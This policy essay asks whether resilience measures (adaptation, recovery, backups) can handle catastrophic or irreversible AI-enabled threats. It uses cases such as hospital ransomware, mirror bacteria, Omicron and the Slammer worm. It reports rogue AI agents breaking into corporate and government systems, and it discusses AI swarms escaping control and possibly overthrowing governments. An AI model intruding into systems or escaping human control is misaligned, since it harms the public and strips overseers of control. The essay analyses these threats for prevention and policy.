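# Can societal resilience cope with catastrophic, fast or irreversible AI-enabled threats?

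## What resilience means and what it takes for granted

Societal resilience is a society's capacity to adapt to, withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. In AI policy, the term covers measures based on the expectation that dangerous AI capabilities will spread. These measures are meant to limit and repair the damage outside the AI systems themselves, in hospitals, power grids, laboratories and public health agencies.

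In February 2026 ransomware, software that locks an organisation's data until the owner pays, cut the University of Mississippi Medical Center off from its electronic records. News From The States reported that staff worked for nine days without Wi-Fi or phone lines and used paper charts, some for the first time in their careers. The hospital cancelled outpatient procedures and imaging, then regained its records and planned to reopen its clinics with extended hours, according to SC Media's *University of Mississippi Medical Center restores operations after 9-day ransomware attack*. An engineered disease that killed everyone would leave nobody to carry out such a recovery, even if the backups were intact. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a civilisational disaster, concludes that people have to prevent biological extinction because rebuilding institutions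 cannot reverse it.

In 2026 it became pressing to know how far the methods that work for the hospital carry over towards the second case. Rogue AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into hundreds of corporate and government systems that year, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), and OpenAI announced a pause in training its most advanced models. In lectures published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, warned that a swarm of AI models outside human control could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. Meanwhile the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit behind the company, was making resilience a major funding programme, which Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* called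 "the work of our generation".

### From a capability to its damage

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, trace the damage from an AI system through five steps. Someone develops a capability. It then diffuses, meaning it becomes available to various users. Someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, on purpose or by accident. If harm results, the first damaging event is the initial harm, and what follows from it is the impact, which might be measured in lives, money or national security.

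The running example is spear phishing, which means sending fraudulent messages tailored to a particular recipient. A criminal uses a general-purpose AI model to automate such messages and targets the staff of an arms manufacturer. The initial harm occurs when a message works and the criminal gets into the company's sensitive files. The impact comes later, if the criminal sells the files to a foreign state that copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die as a result.

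Governments and companies can intervene before the first two steps, for instance by training models to refuse dangerous requests or by releasing them in stages. Bernardi and colleagues call these capability-modifying interventions and expect them to become less effective as training gets cheaper. They cite an estimate that the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. Adaptation complements these interventions by reducing the harm a capability does while taking its existence and spread as given. It can happen at three points in the chain.

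Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. The arms company can make its staff's names and contact details hard to find, and a state can deter the criminal with a credible threat of punishment. Defence lowers his chance of success if he tries anyway. The company trains its staff, installs tools that flag suspicious emails, and lets only a few employees open the most sensitive files, with approval from others. Remedy limits the harm once he has got in. The company might have planted misleading documents on its servers to make what he steals less useful, and a government might give engineers with unwritten know-how fewer reasons to work for the foreign buyer. The remedy for an everyday financial scam is simpler. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language essay on the same framework, suggests insurance or compensation that returns some or all of the victim's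 money.

All of these remedies need an organization that still functions after the harm, such as a company, a government or an insurer. That requirement is easily met when the harm is a stolen password. But Bernardi and colleagues also apply their chain to a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers, whose impact, they allow, could be an existential catastrophe. One remedy they list is for government agencies to remove harmful AI decision-makers from their positions, much as antitrust agencies act against companies. They offer this as an illustration and make no claim about its merits. Still, if control over society had already passed to AI systems, it is hard to see why the agencies would have kept the power to do this.

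### A cycle that has to keep running

For Bernardi and colleagues, a society is resilient if it has a strong capacity to adapt to the risks that AI creates or worsens. To adapt, it has to identify, forecast and assess those risks, then find and weigh possible responses. It then has to carry out the responses it chooses, measure whether they work, and start the cycle again.

The first step depends on information, and getting it early gives people more time to act. Developers can report large training runs before a model exists and test the model before they release it. After release, records of its use and of any problems provide more information. The US research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H, for example, invested in hardening infrastructure before AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities had spread widely.

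Road safety is the encouraging precedent. Deaths rose with the number of vehicles, then began to fall from around 1970 even as vehicle numbers kept growing. The essay credits seat belts, airbags, crumple zones, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving. This is a fair precedent for many AI harms, but the improvement took decades and depended on each crash killing only a few people and leaving everyone else alive to learn from it.

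Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI development may raise problems faster than institutions can implement solutions, and that some risks may threaten "permanent and irreversible damage when a pathway to harm proceeds unchecked, even temporarily". Their example is fairly mild. They describe a large disruption of the labour market that leads to social instability, which would be harder to deal with than the early stages of automation. But the warning also applies to far worse harms, because a cycle of adaptation that improves by measuring its own failures is of little use against a failure that ends the cycle. They deny that adaptation guarantees zero harm, and add that it should not free developers to make risky deployment decisions.

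### Withstanding, recovering, changing

The Mississippi hospital withstood the attack by switching to paper, and it recovered when it got its records back. Whether it then changed so that the same attack would fail next time is a separate question. A society can be good at one of these three things and bad at the others.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which had expert advisers from over 30 countries, sorts the measures along similar lines. Some measures resist a shock before it happens. For example, laboratories that make DNA to order can screen the orders for dangerous sequences. Others absorb the shock. In a cyberattack, operators isolate the infected part of a network while backup systems keep critical services going; in an outbreak, health authorities trace contacts and impose quarantine. Recovery measures restore essential functions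 after the harm, using offline copies of data after a cyberattack or stockpiled vaccines and antibiotics in an outbreak. The last group consists of lasting changes that leave society less vulnerable to the next shock, such as incident reporting or stronger international rules on biosecurity. Bengio and colleagues use "adapt" only for these later changes, while Bernardi and colleagues also use it for defences that are ready before anyone attacks.

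Recovery and change can conflict. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025), which proposes indicators for measuring a country's resilience to AI risks, describes a tension between coping, which preserves a system as it was, and adapting or transforming it, which may mean giving up the old arrangement. For example, a hospital that rebuilds its network exactly as it was before a cyberattack has recovered, but it is as exposed as before.

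*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes between response, recovery and resilience for AI systems that escape control. Response means containing the system and then removing the threat, recovery means repairing the damage afterward, and resilience means preparing infrastructure and institutions beforehand. Gruetzemacher argues that poor preparation leaves more for recovery to address and makes it slower, costlier and less likely to succeed. He would judge a recovery by whether it preserves the continuity of government and keeps humanity's options open, as well as by its speed.

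Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work in an AI context. They rate incident response in cybersecurity as relatively mature and the detection of AI-generated content as still at an early stage. Much of the confidence in resilience comes from experience with other disasters.

### What the strategy needs

*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) stresses that resilience is always resilience to a given threat. A country that copes well with ransomware may do badly in a pandemic. For any threat, a strategy of limiting, absorbing and repairing harm depends on six conditions. The hospital attack met them well enough that they went unnoticed.

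1. People survive, and they have the means to rebuild. The hospital's doctors and nurses were still there and still knew their work. After a worse event the survivors would also need food, tools, technical knowledge and some kind of working government.

2. Somebody sees the threat in time. Ransomware is hard to overlook, since the records stop opening. Harm from AI may be much less obvious: Bernardi and colleagues observe that AI's part in causing it is often indirect and diffuse, far more so than in the case of smoking.

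3. The response moves faster than the harm. Nine days on paper were bearable because the damage did not multiply from one day to the next, as an infection can. Defenders also need time to prepare, and how much they get depends on the adaptation buffer, the interval between the first sight of a dangerous capability and its wide availability.

4. There is capacity to spare. The hospital could postpone operations and reschedule them. Had every hospital in the country lost its records in the same week, the backlog would have been of another order and there would have been no unaffected hospital to lean on.

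5. The systems that people need for recovery stay intact. An offline backup helps only if the attacker cannot reach it, and the people who restore it need electricity, transport and a way to talk to each other. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012 the airports reopened fairly quickly, Bengio and colleagues recount, but flights stayed disrupted because road and rail delays kept airline employees from getting to work.

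6. Defence is affordable. In 2020 the University of Vermont Medical Center lost its electronic records for 28 days after a cyberattack, at a cost of about $65 million. If attackers can cause losses like that for very little money, and can do it again and again, a defender may repel or repair every attack and still run out of funds.

Remedy depends on nearly all of these conditions, while other measures depend on fewer. Preventing the harmful use, for example, does not require survivors to rebuild, though someone must foresee the danger and pay for the measure in advance. The conditions also affect one another. A late warning leaves less time to respond, and a slow response lets the harm grow until it exceeds the spare capacity.

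### From ordinary harm to existential catastrophe

The two hospital attacks sit near the bottom of the scale. Some laws on advanced AI set a considerably higher threshold for a critical incident or critical risk. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote a Harvard study of AI-enabled terrorism, told the Harvard Gazette that he and his co-authors had borrowed thresholds of this kind: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. The Vermont attack cost about a fifteenth of that amount.

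A catastrophe here means harm on the scale of millions of deaths, or the failure of essential services across at least one country. A pandemic that kills several million people would count, and so would a national blackout that lasts for months. An attack that kills 50 people can be a critical incident in law, but a million deaths is 20,000 times as many. Even a catastrophe of that size would leave most of humanity alive, with most of what people know about rebuilding.

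An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second requires no deaths. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states have served human interests largely because they needed human participation. As AI systems take over the work and the decisions, that need fades, and so does the influence people had through voting, spending and being indispensable. According to the paper, this could end in an effectively irreversible loss of human influence. If that happened, people might be unable to repair what had gone wrong.

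Irreversible harm is harm that cannot be undone on any timescale that matters to those affected, and it can be small or large. A single death is irreversible, and so is the theft of medical files. The Mississippi hospital could restore its own copy of the data, but it could not retrieve a copy taken by the attackers. When News From The States reported on the case, it was unclear whether they had taken one. Bengio and colleagues similarly point out that developers cannot undo the public release of an AI model's weights, the numerical values that allow others to run and modify the model.

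Preparation sometimes determines whether a harm is reversible. Gruetzemacher divides loss-of-control scenarios into those where regaining control would be extremely costly and those where it would be impossible. Planning for response and recovery makes sense only for the first kind. The second kind has to be addressed before control is lost, and he argues that security engineering, such as keeping physical shutdown controls for energy infrastructure in human hands, can turn some impossible cases into extremely costly ones.

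*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses two probabilities to relate catastrophe to existential catastrophe. The first, p, is the chance of a given civilisation-scale catastrophe. The second, Q, is the chance that humanity then avoids every existential endpoint, whether biological, civilisational or a loss of human agency. The chance of a catastrophe that ends in one of those endpoints is therefore p × (1 − Q). If, for illustration, p is 10% and Q is 95%, that chance is 0.5%, and either halving p or raising Q to 97.5% would halve it. Avoidance and defence act mostly on p, while stockpiles, backups and plans for rebuilding act on Q. For a disease that kills everyone, Q is zero, and stockpiles and plans for rebuilding cannot raise it.

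## Failures that leave no chance to recover

Societies have learned much of what they know about surviving disasters by living through them. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky built a theory of safety on this idea in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, which means predicting a danger and preventing it before it does damage, with resilience, which means coping with a danger after it has appeared and learning from it. Resilience has a broader meaning in AI policy. For example, Bengio and colleagues count screening DNA orders as a resilience measure, but Wildavsky would have called it anticipation.

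### Learning from error

Resilience, as Wildavsky describes it, works by trial and error. Many people try something new, and some of them fail. As long as the failures are small and scattered, others can see what went wrong, correct it and carry on. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter he wrote days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, Wildavsky (1979) observed that first models are rarely reliable and that later generations remove the faults. He thought the steam engine would never have survived if nobody could try anything without a guarantee against harm.

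Anticipation also requires knowledge that people often lack. Wildavsky and Wildavsky argue in *Risk and Safety* that regulators who want to prevent a harm have to know what it will be like, how likely it is and which remedy will work without making things worse. Resilience needs less foresight because it relies on general resources, such as wealth, knowledge, organisation and communications, that people can apply to problems nobody predicted.

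Learning by trial and error depends on what Wildavsky called the rule of sacrifice, which *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990) singles out as central to his book. The rule is that the whole stays safe because its parts take risks. If a company's new boiler explodes, the company may go bankrupt, but the industry learns to build better boilers. Backups divide risk in a similar way, though Wildavsky added that they do so only if a part and its backup fail independently. Trial and error therefore can't work when a single trial puts the whole at risk, because an error would leave nobody to learn from it.

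Wildavsky knew that some dangers are too large to learn from. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) imagined conditions so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the system and cause a catastrophe. People would then, they wrote, "need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover". The 1979 letter proposes guarding in advance against only the most likely or most dangerous evils and leaving the rest to resilience.

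However, the book's main rule for choosing between the strategies depends more on knowledge than on the size of the danger. As Short reports it, Wildavsky prefers resilience unless people can both predict the change well and know what to do about it, because anticipation may otherwise do more harm than good. This is sensible advice about a suspect food additive, but for a poorly understood danger that could kill everyone, it means relying on a recovery that cannot happen. Short judged that the near-universal preference for resilience rests on assumptions that are "at least questionable, and at worst dangerous".

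*Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988), a study of how the United States regulates risky technologies, describes where trial and error breaks down. Morone and Woodhouse point out that some trials affect the entire globe, so billions of people share the consequences of an error. The damage may be irreversible, as when a species dies out or a polluted aquifer needs centuries to clear. The error may also stay hidden for years, as with the pesticide DDT, where persuasive evidence against it took about 25 years to accumulate. They advise assuming the worst at first and testing deliberately, on a small scale, instead of waiting to learn from experience.

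### The arithmetic of ruin

Suppose a society faces the same chance p of ruin each year, where ruin is a loss it cannot recover from. Its chance of surviving the first year is 1 − p. To survive two years, it has to survive the first and then the second, so the chance is (1 − p) × (1 − p). The chance of surviving n years is therefore (1 − p)^n.

| Yearly chance of ruin | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years |
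|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 37% | about 0.004% |
| 0.1% | about 90% | about 37% |
| 1% at first, halving every ten years | about 82% | about 82% |

These percentages are illustrations. Nobody can measure the yearly chance of human extinction by counting past cases, because there are none.

Because p includes only events from which nobody recovers, better recovery from lesser disasters changes the 37% and 90% figures only where such a disaster would otherwise have grown into ruin. A country could halve the deaths from every flood, blackout and epidemic, saving a great many lives, without lowering p.

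The last row of the table shows how much the result depends on p staying constant. Even a small yearly risk adds up to a large one over time if it stays the same, but if the danger shrinks quickly enough, a society can live through a bad period and have a good chance of lasting indefinitely. The formula also assumes that the years are independent, which would be false if several dangers had a common cause, because one bad year would then make the next more dangerous.

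If a hundred companies each run a 1% risk of bankruptcy once, about one will fail and the other 99 will learn from it. A single company that runs the same risk a hundred times in a row has a 37% chance of surviving. Wildavsky's argument for trial and error is about the hundred companies, but humanity as a whole is in the position of the single one.

### Four kinds of irreversible loss

Extinction is the simplest case, since it leaves nobody to recover.

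Collapse leaves survivors but destroys the states, trade and services on which most of them depended. Recovery may be slow or never come. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay that reads Wildavsky alongside Cormac McCarthy's post-apocalyptic novel *The Road*, notes that Wildavsky's concept of resilience assumes a functioning society, with markets to pass on information and institutions to store what people learn. The father in the novel learns by trial and error every day, when he decides which road to take or which cellar to open, but what he learns helps only him and his son. A collapse becomes permanent if the survivors never rebuild the means of learning from each other.

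Political lock-in takes away people's power to change the regime, but it can leave them and their services intact. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that past totalitarian states weakened when their founders died and when their leaders compared them with freer, richer neighbours. A totalitarian world government would have no neighbours, and better surveillance could protect it from internal opponents. A similar loss of power might also happen gradually, as AI systems took over the work and decisions that gave people influence. Ordinary resilience does not help here and might do harm, because backup systems and quick repairs would also keep the regime running.

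The fourth kind is the release of something that spreads by itself. An organism that finds food and has few enemies multiplies, whereas an oil spill thins out with time. To recall the organism, people would have to find every descendant. Once an AI model's weights are public, they cannot be recalled either, though in that case people make the copies. A self-spreading organism might do limited damage, or it might cause a collapse or an extinction, but nobody will know how bad it will be until it is too late to prevent the release.

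Whether a loss counts as irreversible also depends on who has to recover. In the 2002 essay that gave the study of existential risk its vocabulary, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classed genocide as a local disaster, terminal for the people destroyed but not for humanity. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, calls this callous and too narrow to be useful. It argues that those who commit genocide try to permanently eliminate a way of being human, which comes close to the permanent loss of human potential that Bostrom counts as existential. Humanity can still survive the loss of a people, so the criticism does not refute Bostrom's distinction. But if policymakers consider only whether humanity recovers, they will miss losses that are final for millions of people.

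### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria are the clearest example of a release that nobody could reverse. Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed components and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms. None exists, and evolution could not produce one from existing life, but scientists might one day make one in a laboratory. In December 2024, 38 researchers warned against making one in the *Science* article *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). The article drew attention partly because some of these researchers had long hoped to create such bacteria.

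Adamala and colleagues worry mainly that mirror bacteria would evade immune defences. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by how molecules fit together, and a mirror-image molecule fits badly. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into fragments, a step that normally helps the immune system identify an intruder, and did not reliably lead to antibodies. Ordinary bacteria get through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs all the time, and immune defences usually clear them. The researchers fear that mirror bacteria would get in the same way, meet a much weaker response and multiply until they killed the host. Because mirror bacteria would not need to be adapted to a particular host, they might infect an unusually wide range of animals and plants.

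Outside the body, many of the viruses and microscopic predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would have trouble infecting or eating mirror bacteria. Mirror bacteria would also have disadvantages, such as less access to some nutrients, but they might still spread through many ecosystems, evolving as they went and repeatedly exposing people, animals and crops to infection. They could drive vulnerable plant and animal species to extinction, according to McCarty and Moorhouse's summary, in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, of the technical report behind the article.

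This is especially awkward for Wildavsky's theory. According to Katzman's (1988) review of *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky illustrates resilience with the human body overcoming infections and ecosystems recovering from disruption. If the warning is right, a mirror bacterium would weaken both defences at once.

Mirror antibiotics might save some patients, and resistant crops might save some harvests, but Adamala and colleagues see no way to deploy such measures throughout the world's ecosystems and think them very unlikely to stop or reverse the spread of mirror bacteria. They also doubt that containment would be reliable. Scientists could make the bacteria depend on a substance that exists only in the laboratory, but evolution or human error might defeat that safeguard, and other groups could repeat the work without it. They therefore recommend that authorities not permit research aimed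 at creating mirror bacteria, that funders not support it, and that governments consider monitoring purchases of certain components. They would not restrict most research on individual mirror molecules, since these may be useful as medicines and cannot reproduce.

Part of the debate since then has been about how much time there is. The 2024 article put the capability at least a decade away. *The story of mirror life* (June 2025) quotes the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak, one of the 38, calling it "probably quite some ways off", and reports estimates from 10 to 50 years. Two of his co-authors, writing for Think Global Health, gave 10 to 30 years. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Kate Adamala, who used to work towards mirror cells, said that she could list the remaining steps and that none relied on a breakthrough that might never come. The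 Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* adds that progress in synthetic biology and AI is bringing mirror life closer.

The handedness that hides a mirror bacterium from the immune system may also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells. British scientific advisers raised this point, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language survey of the debate in 2026. No one has observed a complete mirror organism, so the warning about mirror bacteria extrapolates from single molecules and general biology. This is good evidence that parts of the immune response would fail, weaker evidence that the bacteria would thrive in a living host, and still weaker evidence that they would take over ecosystems.

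Policy has nonetheless moved towards prevention. According to kz24.news, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned in 2026 that the consequences of mirror life could be catastrophic, and in July of that year the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy to stop anyone in the world from creating it. Specialists in synthetic biology, biosafety and regulation met in Singapore on 28 September to discuss it. The Economist also called for limits on AI systems that might help create mirror life.

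There is a good case for preventing mirror bacteria even by Wildavsky's standards. The remedy is known and would mean giving up little, because Adamala and colleagues expect few benefits from the bacteria that scientists could not obtain in other ways. Work on mirror bacteria is also still at an early enough stage to stop. By contrast, Short agreed with Wildavsky in 1990 that resilience was the better strategy for biotechnology in general, on the grounds that it had already advanced too far for anyone to stop it.

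### The case for special precaution

Several arguments support more caution about irreversible harms than their probability and immediate damage alone would justify. They rest on different reasons why irreversibility matters, so they support different degrees of caution.

Bostrom concluded in a 2002 essay that people cannot handle existential risks by waiting to see what happens and then limiting the damage, because they would have no later chance to use what they learned. He also counts the loss of everyone who might have lived afterwards. On that view, extinction is far worse than the death of 99% of the population, because only extinction rules out all later generations. Readers who give little weight to people who might never exist will find extinction less exceptional, though it would still kill everyone alive.

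*The Precautionary Principle* (2014), by the statistician and essayist Nassim Taleb and others, argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis breaks down when people repeatedly take a risk that carries some chance of ruin, for the reason the survival formula gives. Taleb and his co-authors would reserve strict precaution for harm that can spread through a whole system, and leave local harm to normal risk management. They therefore see no need for special precaution about small-scale nuclear reactors, but they want severe limits on genetically modified crops. The conclusion about crops is controversial, and it shows how much their test depends on judging correctly what can spread.

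In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a more modest argument that does not depend on catastrophe. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* considers whether to develop a natural area when the development cannot be reversed and people will later learn more about its costs. Waiting keeps both choices open, which has a value of its own, now called option value.

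Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project brings in 2 units in its first year and cannot be undone once it starts. At the end of that year, research will show whether its later effects are worth a gain of 20 or a loss of 10, with even odds. Starting now is worth 2 + ½ × 20 − ½ × 10 = 7 on average. Waiting a year gives up the first 2 units but lets the planners cancel the project if the news is bad, so it is worth ½ × 20 + ½ × 0 = 10. They should wait, even though the project looks profitable today. If they could stop it after a year without loss, starting now would be worth 12, so waiting is better only because the project cannot be undone.

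The legal scholar Cass Sunstein turned this into a rule for regulators in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). When a loss is irreversible and its likelihood uncertain, he argues, they should be willing to pay extra to keep their options open, much as an investor pays for the right to decide later. How much they should pay depends on how bad the loss could be and on what they give up by waiting. Sunstein's position is the easiest of these to apply to an actual decision, because it has regulators work out how much a precaution is worth instead of simply imposing a ban.

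### What precaution costs

Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. If a regulator holds back a drug for five years and it turns out to be safe, patients it might have saved will have died in the meantime. Sunstein himself stresses that there can be irreversible losses on both sides of a decision. Wildavsky and Wildavsky make the same complaint about San Francisco's precautionary law of 2003, which allowed the city to act against threats of serious or irreversible damage without full scientific certainty. They argue that such a rule assumes the regulation itself does not damage health. They cite an estimate that, for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing, a 15% rise in income reduces risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace.

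Precaution can even make a catastrophe more likely. Wildavsky argued that guarding against every conceivable danger raises costs, drives out small organisations and concentrates risk in large ones. When an unexpected danger then arises, the response is uniform and probably late and wrong. People may also have already used up the resources they needed to cope with it. Wildavsky and Weiner call this erring "by exhaustion", since the evils that might occur are practically limitless.

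Many feared disasters have not happened. In the mid-1970s, many people feared that splicing genes from one organism into another would create new epidemics. Morone and Woodhouse reported that by 1988 thousands of these experiments had been done without a known health problem. They also found that no American civilian technology had caused a catastrophe, despite many serious warnings. After studying how regulators had handled these risks, they credited this record partly to precautions, including deliberate testing and protections against the worst case. When a feared disaster doesn't happen, the warning may have been wrong, or people may have acted on it.

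These objections are much stronger against precaution as a general attitude than against a ban on making mirror bacteria, which would end a few research projects but leave the useful molecules available. A ban on a technology with large benefits would need stronger evidence of ruin or a much narrower scope.

Extinction would be so great a loss that almost any expense can also appear justified if someone can imagine how it might help humanity survive. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) conservatively estimates that extinction would prevent 10^16 future lives. Reducing its probability by a millionth of a percentage point (10^−8) would then save 100 million lives on average. But nobody can tell whether a given policy achieves a reduction that small, and it might just as well increase the risk by the same amount. Wildavsky and Wildavsky compare the precautionary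 principle to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however small the chance that he exists.

The survival formula does not make such cases urgent. With a yearly chance of ruin of one in a million, the chance of getting through a century is 99.99%, and it would take nearly 700,000 years to fall to 50%. Repetition makes a danger urgent when the yearly chance is around 1% or 0.1%, but it makes little practical difference here. To exclude the fantasies, it is sensible to ask for a mechanism that experts can examine and some evidence for each of its steps, rather than accept any possibility that nobody can rule out. Mirror bacteria pass that test, despite the doubts about infection.

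The remaining reply is that humanity is good at recovering. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans in the 14th century, but European civilisation did not collapse, as the philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Precipice* (2020). When the palaces of Mycenaean Greece fell around 1200 BC, the Greeks lost writing for about four centuries before regaining it. People also invented farming independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that survivors who had lost it could reinvent it. According to Bostrom, the Spanish flu, the two world wars and the Holocaust are barely visible on a graph of world population in the 20th century.

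This is evidence that a collapse need not be permanent, and it should lower estimates of how often a catastrophe turns into ruin. But the Greeks got their new alphabet from the Phoenicians, and a worldwide collapse would leave no neighbours to borrow from. The historical record also could not include a human extinction, however close humanity has come to one, because only a species that survived can study it. And total population can recover even when some peoples do not. The Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, quoted in *Endgame Philosophy*, writes that Indigenous peoples have already endured ecosystem collapse, forced relocation and the breakdown of their cultures.

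In the cases where societies recovered, the cause of the disaster eventually receded. The plague subsided long enough for survivors to farm, trade and have children. Mirror bacteria established in soil and animals, however, might keep infecting people as they tried to rebuild. A locked-in regime, or AI systems that had escaped human control, could deliberately try to stop them.

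## Harm that spreads faster than the response

Unlike the damage at the Mississippi hospital, an epidemic or a computer worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) keeps growing while people decide what to do. Whether they can contain it depends on how fast it grows and how long their response takes.

### What a delay costs

If the number of cases doubles every T days and the response takes D days to have an effect, cases grow by a factor of 2^(D/T) in the meantime. With a doubling time of three days, a 30-day delay multiplies cases about 1,000-fold (2^10 = 1,024), while a 15-day delay multiplies them 32-fold (2^5). Halving the delay therefore cuts the number of cases to about a thirtieth.

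Slowing the spread works as well as speeding up the response. If the doubling time rises from three days to six, cases again grow only 32-fold in 30 days.

The formula describes only early growth. At a three-day doubling time, a single case would become more than ten billion in 100 days, which exceeds the world's population. Real outbreaks slow well before that, because infected people increasingly meet others who are already infected or immune.

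The delay D has four stages. Detection lasts from the first case until someone recognises the threat. Decision is the time officials or managers then take to choose a response. Production means developing and making what the response requires, such as a vaccine or a software fix, and distribution means getting it to the people or machines that need it. Responders can shorten D by overlapping these stages, for instance by manufacturing a vaccine before its trials are over. Speeding up a single stage shortens D by no more than the length of that stage, which may be only a day.

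### Omicron and the 100 Days Mission

Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and British regulators became the first to authorise a fully tested vaccine on 2 December, 326 days later. By then the disease had caused about 1.5 million recorded deaths. Distribution took longer, and at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

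The 100 Days Mission is an international effort to develop "safe, effective and affordable" tests, treatments and vaccines within 100 days of someone identifying a pandemic threat (Health Policy Watch, *Geopolitical Risk Is Undermining Global Pandemic Preparedness*). In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), the biologist Kevin Esvelt argued that even 100 days would be too slow. He wrote that the Omicron variant had infected a quarter of people in the United States 100 days after scientists in South Africa sequenced it on 11 November 2021.

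His starting date is about a week too early. Viana, Moyo and colleagues (2022) report in *Rapid epidemic expansion of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant in southern Africa* that health workers in Botswana collected four of the first samples on 11 November 2021, but scientists there did not sequence them until 17 and 18 November. A South African team had its own results on 19 November. Counted from 18 November, the 100 days end on 26 February 2022.

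The American figure comes from a survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Clarke, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Seroprevalence of Infection-Induced SARS-CoV-2 Antibodies*, tested tens of thousands of blood samples every four weeks for antibodies produced by infection but not by the vaccines used in the United States. The share of people with these antibodies rose from 33.5% in December 2021 to 57.7% in February 2022, an increase of 24.2 percentage points. Some of that increase came from the earlier Delta variant, which was still circulating in December. But the survey could not count reinfections, and it may have missed some infections in vaccinated people. The samples also came from patients who were having blood tests anyway. Esvelt's estimate of a quarter is therefore reasonable, and the true number of infections may well have been higher.

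Omicron spread faster than a new vaccine could be prepared, and slow detection was not the main reason. Viana and colleagues estimate that the Omicron viruses they analysed had a common ancestor around 9 October, about six weeks before the first sequences. The World Health Organization declared Omicron a variant of concern only three days after scientists uploaded a genome. By 16 December, laboratories had found it in 87 countries. A new vaccine ready in late February would have missed the American wave, which peaked in January.

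Estimates of Omicron's doubling time vary by place and by study. *The Spread of SARS-CoV-2 Variant Omicron* (2022) gives 3.3 days for the South African province of Gauteng, 2.7 days for KwaZulu-Natal and 2.0 days for Denmark, while Viana and colleagues' estimates from viral genomes range from 2.8 days for Gauteng to 5.1 days for southern Africa. Over a 30-day delay, cases that double every two days grow about 33,000-fold, and cases that double every five days grow 64-fold. A comparison within one country is easier to interpret. *Assessing the importance of demographic risk factors across two waves of SARS-CoV-2* reports that in Scotland, new Omicron cases doubled every 2.9 days at first, compared with 6.2 days for Delta. At those rates, Omicron cases would have grown about 1,300-fold in 30 days and Delta cases about 29-fold.

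Omicron is an imperfect model for a new pandemic. It spread partly because it could infect people who were immune to earlier variants, and partly because most people no longer took the precautions of 2020. Many people already had some protection against severe illness, so a quarter of the country could catch the virus without society breaking down. If Omicron had been as lethal as some of the viruses that worry Esvelt, people would have behaved differently, but they would also have had no existing vaccine.

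The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) describes the mission's target as "not yet achievable in many areas". Vaccines have the most funding, but few new treatments are reaching mid-stage trials. In 2025 the United States closed a network of antiviral research centres and Project NextGen, a vaccine and treatment programme. The Secretariat also warns that the systems for starting a rapid response remain under-tested.

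The Secretariat expects AI to help with vaccine design, finding new uses for existing drugs and disease surveillance, but faster vaccine design would save little time. Esvelt notes that scientists can already design an effective vaccine within 24 hours of sequencing a virus, and that testing, approval, manufacture and above all distribution cause the delay. He proposes a smaller and earlier response to natural outbreaks. Local scientists would sequence the virus within a day of detecting an epidemic, and within ten days manufacturers would supply 100,000 tests and 100,000 doses of a trial vaccine for people around the known cases. If cases double every three days, they grow about tenfold in ten days. A trial vaccine might still contain an outbreak that has grown from 50 cases to 500, but only if the outbreak was detected at 50 cases.

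### The Slammer worm

On 25 January 2003, a computer worm called Slammer, or Sapphire, began spreading through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructs its course from networks that recorded its attempts to infect new machines. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90% of the vulnerable machines, and it infected at least 75,000 in all.

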